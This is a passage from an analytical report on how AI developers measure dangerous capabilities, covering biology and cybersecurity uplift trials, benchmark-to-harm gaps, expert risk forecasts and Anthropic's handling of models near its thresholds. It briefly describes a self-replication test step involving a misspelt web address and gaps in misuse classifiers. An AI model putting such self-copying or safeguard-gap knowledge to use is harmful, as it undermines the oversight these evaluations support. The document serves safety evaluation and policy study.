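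The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. The uplift ratio for Opus 4, which is its group's score divided by the internet-only group's score, was 2.53. Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk, so it had in effect set a safety buffer measured in uplift.

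No score could have reached the upper line, because the internet-only control group averaged 25% and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. The lower line, a ratio of 2.8, corresponds to an average score of 70%, which is 7 points above the Opus 4 group's average. Anthropic reports a margin of 13 points for each group's average but doesn't define it. If these margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% range for the ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, although every plan contained at least one critical failure.

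The cheaper tests in the same system card often ranked the models differently.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift ratio in the planning trial | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts (of 33) | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | middle | lowest | highest |
| First long virology task | lowest | middle | highest |

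On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, all three models beat the experts' average of 22.1%. A developer with its trigger set at that average would have treated Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 alike, although Opus 4 raised people's scores far more in the trial. Only the long virology task, in which a model completes many steps of design and laboratory planning, ranked the models in the same order as the trial.

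### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Someone with a good plan for an experiment may still be unable to make it work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with practical laboratory work. Their randomised trial ran from June to August 2025 and recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other half could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked.

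The researchers gave participants only the goals and left them to find the methods and choose the materials. Three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

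The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The difference just missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. In an analysis they chose after the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

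Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models but weak evidence against a moderate one. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an earlier laboratory pilot with only eight participants. Its procedures were basic, and everyone did so well that the model had little room to help.

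### Why written tests and laboratories disagree

Novices using models from the same period did far better on written questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Forty-seven people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, each working either with or without models. Ten people without such backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models, so this part was not a randomised trial.

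Models raised overall accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. The table shows one of their tests alongside the other two trials.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
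| Written weapons plan, Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

If a developer had set the danger line at a fivefold uplift, these models would have crossed it on the first measure and stayed far below it on the last. Part of the spread arises because success rates can't exceed 100%. When 55% of people can already grow cells, an assistant can raise the success rate by a factor of at most about 1.8.

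The rest has several possible causes. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical terms. A novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that even on the computer-based tasks, models often did better alone than when novices used them. On the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% alone, and people with AI scored 42.2%.

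Laboratory work also requires skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping cultures sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

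In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had also often given incorrect answers. In one example, a model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model got both right.

Bad advice is an obstacle that better models remove, so the 2025 result can't serve as an upper limit for models released since. If poor manual skill were the only obstacle, a developer could count on some of the gap between written tests and laboratory results lasting even as models improve, and could include that part in a safety buffer.

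### Newer models, smaller trials

Anthropic has since run trials with stronger models and people with more training. For the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it gave biologists with doctoral-level training up to 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Every protocol had at least one. The average was 4.3 for the 12 people who used Mythos Preview and 6.6 for the 10 who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

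By itself, Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than two and a half times the expert average. Biologists using the model still made about four fatal mistakes each, which a developer would not have guessed from that score alone. The older Claude Opus 4.5, with 5.6 failures, also did better in this kind of trial than Opus 4.6, although its users could spread their 16 hours over four days and the other models' users had only three.

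Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 failures notable. If the 18 possible failures are equally likely and independent, about 1 protocol in 136 has no failures when the average is 4.3, and about 1 in 7 has none when it is 1.8. Anthropic's threshold is therefore a poor early warning of the first flawless protocol. Because a written protocol is still difficult to carry out, there may be a further margin between that threshold and real harm, but the trial doesn't measure it.

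By June 2026, written scores no longer matched the experts' judgement. Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% on the virology test, slightly less than its predecessor. It also did slightly worse on one of the long virology tasks because it skipped small steps that earned points. Anthropic reports that Deloitte's reviewers still found it more capable overall.

In an exercise on protecting rice from an engineered plant disease, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with someone skilled at using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs outperformed all the specialist pairs. If specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five, so the result is compatible with the model having erased the specialists' advantage, but the exercise was too small to show this. It also had no group without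 AI, so graders could only estimate that the work would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days.

### Developers with and without AI

In software, researchers can make a similar comparison without harmless stand-ins. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

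At the time, the best models could solve about 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. That score was little help in predicting whether AI would save an expert time on a familiar project. The developers' own impressions were no more reliable, so companies that survey their staff to judge how much a model speeds up research may be misled.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original developers took part again and now finished tasks 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new developers were 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower).

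METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One participant avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out work that AI speeds up this much makes AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than the one it measured.

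Trials of dangerous capabilities could have the same problem. As people come to rely on AI, fewer will be able or willing to act as a realistic control group.

### Code that passes the tests

Automatic scoring may be another reason for the gap between benchmarks and useful work. SWE-bench Verified counts a solution as correct if it passes a set of tests, but a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and leaves the rest of the program intact. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether each came from a person or a model.

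To allow for differences of opinion, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of these, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below their automatic scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

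If the difference is the same for tasks of every length, it can be converted into a difference in time horizon. On tasks where a model produces acceptable work half the time, its automatic success rate would be 74%. Under METR's formula, with β equal to 1, the model's horizon for acceptable work is then about a third of its usual 50% horizon. If horizons double every 131 days, the horizon for acceptable work lags the usual one by six and a half months.

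A developer shouldn't simply add those months to its safety buffer. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults. Some faults also matter less to an attacker than to a maintainer, since an untidy program can still break into a computer. The maintainers rejected some code for being untidy and some for not working, so a developer would have to count only the rejections for faults that would also stop an attacker.

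METR found weak evidence that the 24-point gap was growing, which would make it harder to correct for than a constant gap. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores. When METR counted only models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, which could easily be due to chance. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write them to check one particular fix, so they may reject a different solution that works. When METR's maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, they found this in only one.

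### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index suggests that scores on realistic work can rise quickly, so they may not give developers more warning than benchmark questions do, even though the work is harder. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, along with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

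The increase from 2.5% to 41.3% averages about 0.26 in log-odds per month. If a score of 50% meant danger, a developer that wanted six months' notice would have needed a trigger at about 17%. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles rose faster and would have required a trigger at 1.6%, which is harder to measure. Even at this slower rate, a score of 2.5% in October 2025 would not have meant that the danger was many years away.

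The index measures how much paid work models can do, which is close to what economists want to know. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophic harm, because designing a product or editing a video uses few of the skills needed for an attack.

### Why trials can't set the trigger alone

Trials take so long that better models usually exist by the time the results come out. Hong and colleagues began theirs in June 2025 and published in February 2026, and two of the companies released new models before the eight-week trial ended. If effective compute at the frontier grows ninefold a year, it grew just over fourfold between the start of the trial and its publication. A buffer based on the result has to cover that progress as well. The delay is one reason Anthropic has spoken of a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds.

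Detecting small effects also takes very large trials. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying uplift. If 5% of people succeed without AI, the standard formula gives a trial size of about 76 people per group to detect a fivefold uplift, about 270 to detect 2.8-fold and more than 700 to detect a doubling. Even with about 76 people per group, participants in Hong and colleagues' trial spent a total of more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory.

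The stand-in tasks leave out part of what an attacker has to do. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and its materials, and did not require them to combine the tasks into one project. The tasks are therefore easier than a real attempt, so success in such a trial would come before the real danger and leave some buffer, though nobody has measured its size.

Volunteers differ from attackers in ways that could make a trial overstate or understate the danger. The participants worked fixed hours and were not allowed to study the subject at home. A determined attacker might spend years on the problem or recruit a trained biologist, but would also have to work in secret. It is not clear which users gain the most from a model. Experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most with subjects the user knew least about, though one suggested that people just miss errors outside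 their own field. In its chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that users with more expertise gained more from the model.

Measured uplift can also depend on which tools the comparison group is assumed to have. Anthropic now compares its models with what people could do using the tools of 2023, when AI was much weaker. A company that used today's freely available models as the baseline would report less uplift for the same product. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, both groups received the key scientific paper, and AI gave no measurable advantage. The group without AI scored 58.2%, and the group with it scored 53.4%.

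### Using trials to calibrate cheaper tests

Developers don't have to run a trial for every release if earlier trials can show how results on a faster test relate to uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues propose fitting an equation that predicts uplift from a model's benchmark scores. A developer could then estimate each new model's uplift within days and run another trial only when the estimate came close to the threshold.

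Suppose several trials show that uplift rises steadily from 1.2 to 2.4 as a benchmark score rises from 30% to 60%, or by 0.04 per point. A danger line at an uplift of 2.8 would then correspond to a score of 70%. If the equation's predictions are sometimes 0.5 too low, the developer should set the trigger no higher than a predicted uplift of 2.3, or a score of 57.5%. It would then subtract its usual allowances for progress and later elicitation. A real developer could use an equation like this to find the score that means danger, which the invented developer at the start already knew was 80 points.

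None of the biology trials described here fits such an equation. Anthropic's planning trial comes closest, with three models and several benchmarks, but two of those benchmarks rank the models in the wrong order. With so few models, an equation that uses three benchmarks could match the results perfectly and still predict nothing. METR's maintainer study calibrates an automatic score against human judgement for five models, but it predicts whether code is acceptable, which is not a measure of harm.

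Before researchers rely on a stand-in task, Vaccaro and colleagues would require it to explain, for example, more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks. A task that barely met this threshold would reduce the typical prediction error by about 13% compared with guessing the average every time, so a developer would still need almost as large a buffer as without it.

Better benchmarks might predict uplift more accurately. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which a model must interpret raw experimental data. The ambiguous images and failed experiments in these tasks are closer to what troubled the novices than textbook questions are. To find out whether the scores track uplift, researchers would have to run the benchmark on the same models they give to people in a trial.

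Researchers could also reuse data from completed trials. The laboratory trial recorded what novices asked at each stage. Researchers could put the same questions to every new model and have experts mark the answers. This would show how quickly the advice is improving, but not whether a novice could act on it.

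## Expert forecasts and risk models that turn scores into probabilities of harm

Researchers have run uplift trials for only a few dangers. Some trials are impossible because nobody can recruit a government's best hackers for an experiment, and a trial can test only the models that exist when it starts. To estimate what a higher score would mean, researchers ask experts how likely harm would be if attackers had a model that good.

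### From a test score to an expected loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how SaferAI, a research organisation that works on managing AI risks, has modelled the risk of cyber attacks. Researchers choose one scenario, such as criminals extorting a small business. They estimate the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They multiply these four numbers to get the expected loss per year.

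As in the milestone method, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If B is the model's benchmark result and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are success at three steps, the chance of success is P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × P(s₃ | s₂, B). Each term after the first is the chance of completing a step for someone who has completed the one before.

Researchers first use crime statistics and past cases to estimate every number for a world without useful AI. They then show experts a benchmark task and ask how each number would change if that task were the hardest the attackers' model could solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts discuss their answers and estimate again. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws random values from each expert's ranges and multiplies them to produce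 a range of possible losses.

The table gives an invented example in which every successful attack costs $10 billion.

| Model's score | Attempts a year | Chance of getting in | Chance of taking control | Chance of doing damage | Expected loss a year | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 5 | 20% | 10% | 50% | $0.5 billion | – |
| 40 | 5 | 25% | 16% | 50% | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
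| 60 | 8 | 25% | 20% | 50% | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 80 | 10 | 40% | 25% | 50% | $5 billion | $4.5 billion |

Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add at most $4.5 billion a year to the expected loss. That puts the danger line at a score of 80. A developer that wants a threefold safety buffer in risk sets its trigger at a score of 60, where AI adds a third of that amount. For a ninefold buffer, it sets the trigger at 40. If its models gain two points a month, they take ten months to go from the trigger at 60 to the danger line.

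The example also shows how disagreement between experts can eliminate a buffer. An expert who thinks AI adds three times as much at every score would put the danger line at 60, the same score as the developer's trigger.

### SaferAI's pilot study

SaferAI first tried the method on a single step of an attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create and deploy working malware against a large company. Professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%. The experts spent 15 minutes looking at each of five tasks from the hacking benchmark Cybench. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve these tasks.

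The experts thought the models of the time would raise the chance to 30–35%, and a model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. These figures come from very few people. Of the twenty experts SaferAI invited, seven answered every question, and SaferAI excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood what was being asked.

The experts worked in two groups. For a model that could solve a task of about four hours, the final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group and 33% and 33% in the other. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought that real malware involves many connected problems that competition tasks leave out, and that few people know how to use a model well. Discussion probably widened the gap, since one member of the first group raised their estimate from 40% to 55%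 after talking with the others.

If a developer had set its danger threshold at a 50% chance of success, the first group's estimate would have put this model above it. The second group's estimate would have put the model only about a third of the way from the 25% baseline to the threshold. More Cybench tasks wouldn't resolve this, because the groups disagreed about what success on the tasks implies about real attacks. Cybench also can't show how much more risk later models add, because Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task that Anthropic ran.

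### Nine models of cyber attacks

SaferAI's later work covers whole attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, for scenarios ranging from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by states. The attack steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. Alongside Cybench, the study uses BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay hackers to report them.

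SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine of them estimated ten factors for ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert estimated every factor at five levels of difficulty, making 50 estimates in each of two rounds. Because this process takes weeks or months, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts and make the estimates for the other eight scenarios. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss.

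SaferAI compared human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if three quantities are each 60% too low, the expected loss comes out about 16 times too low. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large, so the results for the other eight scenarios may also be too low.

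In two scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average by excluding the most damaging outcomes.

The human experts disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks got harder. The danger line is likely to be at the difficult end of the scale, so the estimates are least reliable where a developer most needs them. Some answers were also hard to explain. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, and another expert gave the same answer for every task.

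The models leave out any improvement in defences and assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system. SaferAI had no suitable benchmark for steps that involve deceiving people, so the experts had to judge those steps from hacking scores. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) used a similar approach for self-spreading malware. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts and forecasters estimated the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled under a scenario in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits.

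Turning such figures into a limit also requires knowing how much damage cybercrime already does. An extra $10 billion is a 10% increase if current damage is $100 billion a year, but only 1% if it is $1 trillion. Earlier estimates of the total differed by several orders of magnitude. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, 2026) narrowed that range and calculated how much uplift would add $1 billion or $10 billion in damage.

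### Forecasts of an epidemic

The largest survey of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

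The experts answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to an article on Wish Pittsburgh. Most participants did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched them.

The forecast was therefore at least five years too late. A developer that relied on the 2030 date and needed two years to prepare safeguards would have started work in 2028, three years after a model reached the level. To allow for another five-year error, the same developer would have to start as soon as experts put a threshold less than seven years away. For many dangerous capabilities, that would mean starting now. Trends across models are a better guide to timing, although they too have sometimes underestimated the pace of progress. Experts are more useful for judging what a score would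 mean.

That judgement is also uncertain. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey by the same institute, which began after August 2025, when models had already matched the virologists. The earlier forecast implied that the risk should then have been about 1.5%, but the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the two groups were different and the second question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, a developer that had relied on the earlier forecast would have set its danger line at a score that the later group did not associate with higher risk.

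One possible reason is that the first group imagined the virology result arriving in the 2030s, along with many other abilities. The result came early, when models were still weak in other ways.

The later survey's 77 respondents also predicted the results of the eight-week laboratory trial with novices, and they erred in the opposite direction. Their median forecast was that 27% of people with AI would complete the three core tasks, but only 5% did. Virologists predicted 40% and superforecasters 16%. Experts expected models to pass the written test later than they did, but overestimated how much models would help people in a laboratory. These errors don't cancel out in a safety buffer, because the first makes a developer start preparing too late and the second can make it put the danger line too low.

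After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift. A developer could use an estimate like this to convert a limit on risk into a limit on uplift.

### From laboratory skill to expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for GovAI, converts capability scores into probabilities of harm from attacks by individuals or very small groups. To meet its capability threshold, AI must enable an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to produce an influenza virus in a laboratory, and must help them write attack plans that expert judges consider satisfactory.

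Righetti estimates that crossing this threshold without new safeguards would raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The number of people able to make a virus would grow elevenfold, but the risk would grow only sevenfold because the trained biologists whom Righetti considers most likely to try would gain less from AI.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, which may have pulled their answers towards it. Even so, some respondents' ranges for the same quantity did not overlap.

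The uncertainty grew at each stage of the calculation. The reviewers' typical range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths. A developer that states its buffer in expected deaths is closer to measuring the harm it wants to prevent, but it needs a much larger buffer than one that states it in the number of capable people.

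### Starting with the acceptable risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend starting with the harm, whereas most developers choose a capability that sounds dangerous and then look for a test. Under their approach, a company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, for example by limiting how far AI may raise the chance of a cyber attack of a certain size. It then uses a risk model to find the capability at which the risk would exceed that limit, and makes this the capability threshold. In the invented example, the $4.5 billion limit is the risk threshold, and the score of 80 is derived from it.

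Other industries already set such limits. US aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight no more than once in a billion flight hours. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has a model to sell, that the risk is acceptable. Limits in a common unit also let a company compare dangers and spend its safety budget where it reduces risk most. If a new safeguard works better than an old one, the company can switch without changing the limit.

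Estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, and a company held to a numerical limit on risk has a reason to produce low estimates. Someone also has to decide how much harm to accept in exchange for the benefits of AI, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to do this. For now, they would use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

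In March 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed numerical risk thresholds based on a survey of other industries' limits for accidents that kill at least 1,000 people (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024). The highest tolerated rates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year, and the rates considered broadly acceptable were generally 100 times lower. *Responsible Scaling* tentatively suggests setting Anthropic's ASL-4 threshold within the range of highest tolerated rates and its ASL-3 threshold 100 times lower. Both would apply to a model's risk before safeguards. If ASL-4 began at an added risk of 0.01% a year, ASL-3 would begin at 0.0001%.

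One proposal was to set absolute limits on the risk AI adds. Anthropic's tentative ASL-4 threshold for misuse was instead set relative to the risk from other sources, which could change from year to year. Studies also estimate that risk differently, so a company could pick the study that suited it.

A 100-fold gap between the two safety levels may not be enough, because the uncertainty in a single estimate can be nearly as large. Righetti's 90% range for the chance of an epidemic after the threshold is crossed runs from 0.15% to almost 13%, an 85-fold difference.

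The gap may also be too large for the test. In the invented example, the risk that AI adds triples with every 20 points. If that held at all lower scores, a hundredfold buffer would span 84 points, so the trigger for a danger line at 80 would be below zero. The developer would need an easier test to get the warning.

The proposed limits are also far below current forecasts. Experts predicted that a model matching top virologists would raise the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, an increase 120 times the highest proposed limit. Safeguards might not reduce the risk enough to meet that limit. In a related scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The lower figure is still 0.1 percentage points above the baseline,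 an increase ten times the highest limit.

### How far to trust the numbers

Averaging many experts' answers reduces individual mistakes but not shared ones. Experts who read the same papers and have tried the same models can all make the same mistake, as most did about the virology test. A more varied panel should help, and superforecasters did predict the laboratory trial better than virologists. But different kinds of experts can disagree too much to give a usable answer. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes an earlier tournament in which the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01% and the median biorisk expert put it at 1%, so the choice of panel alone could change an estimate by as much as a hundredfold buffer allows for.

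Critics also object that the numbers look more exact than they are. Under the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's example limits, a developer would have to notice when AI raises a yearly risk from 0.3% to 0.3001%, which no expert could judge. Supporters reply that thresholds in words rely on the same guesses without showing them, since a company that decides an AI model could "significantly help" an attacker has also estimated a risk. SaferAI's forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues that a risk model with explicit steps shows where experts disagree, which a single overall forecast would hide. Showing those disagreements is a good reason to build risk models, but it doesn't make their totals accurate enough to set a trigger.

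The hardest objection to answer is that there are too few past events to check the forecasts against. Even if the true risk of an epidemic were 1.5% a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 198 years. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues (2024) argue that a confident answer about AI and biological risk requires both a sound account of how the harm would happen and a robust way of testing it.

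Nuclear regulators also rely on expert estimates for accidents that have rarely or never happened, but they can count how often individual pumps and valves fail. AI researchers can similarly check forecasts of trial results, benchmark scores and steps in an attack. So far, this has made little difference to the final estimate. The forecasters who best predicted the laboratory trial and related questions gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. Individual answers within both groups differed by far more than the gap between these medians.

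Developers can still use these models if they treat the range as the result. If the experts' upper estimates in the invented example are three times their central ones, a cautious developer would put the danger line at 60 and, for a threefold buffer, the trigger at 40. It should also publish every estimate in the model, because halving any one factor halves the total, and outsiders who see only the total can't detect the change.

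## What happened when models neared a threshold

In the biology and hacking cases so far, companies have warned the public between eleven weeks and five months before they began treating a model as dangerous. No company has shown that its model had reached the threshold. The dates therefore show how long each company had to prepare after its warning, but not how far its models were from doing serious harm.

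### Anthropic's yellow line

Anthropic first applied its 2023 policy to a new model with Claude 3 Opus, in spring 2024. It set a red line, past which a model would need ASL-3 safeguards, and a yellow line, made up of easier tests chosen so that any model that failed them would also fail the red-line tests. For example, in one test of whether a model could copy itself, Anthropic left out the step of registering a misspelt version of Anthropic's web address, because the number of convincing misspellings is limited.

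If a model passed the yellow-line tests, Anthropic would pause until it had either strengthened its safeguards or shown with new tests that the model was still below the red line. Claude 3 Opus didn't pass. Staff also estimated its chance of passing after three more months of elicitation work at roughly 30% for the autonomy tests, 30% for at least one of the weapons tests and 5% for the hacking tests. If these outcomes were independent, the chance of a pass in at least one of the three areas was about 53%.

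An Anthropic employee later said that these forecasts partly reflected uncertainty about where the company would set its next yellow lines. The employee saw the forecasts as a guide to which tests needed work, and opposed pausing in response to a high forecast because that could distort the forecasts.

People outside the company disagreed about what the yellow line was. The employee described one margin between the yellow and red lines and another, of 6x in effective compute, between the red line and real danger. But the 2023 policy seemed to define the threshold itself as passing half of the autonomy tasks, the mark that Anthropic now called a yellow line. One critic said Anthropic was ignoring its own policy because it implied that a model could pass this mark without getting ASL-3 safeguards. Another part of the policy described the same mark as the safety buffer, and in October 2024 the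 critic withdrew the accusation and called the policy ambiguous.

If Claude 3 Opus had passed, Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 safeguards immediately under the critic's interpretation, but a harder test might have been enough under its own. Anthropic also disclosed that some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, though it believed the resulting gap was small.

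### Claude Opus 4 and a risk nobody could rule out

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it warned that its next model might well need ASL-3 safeguards. It released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards on 22 May, 87 days later. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, though it had not established that the model could. This was partly because of the trial in which people used the model to write weapons plans. Anthropic released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under the older ASL-2 standard.

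The safeguards were ready on time. They included classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content) and stronger protection of the model's weights. But Anthropic had made the standard easier to meet by narrowing its security requirements earlier that month.

The classifiers also turned out to be less complete than Anthropic believed. The company now regularly assesses its models' dangers in a document called a *Risk Report*. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the second of these reports, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had missed. It then raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, although it still considered the risk low. Three months' notice was enough to install the safeguards, but Anthropic took much longer to discover that part of them wasn't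 working. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing problems it could have kept to itself.

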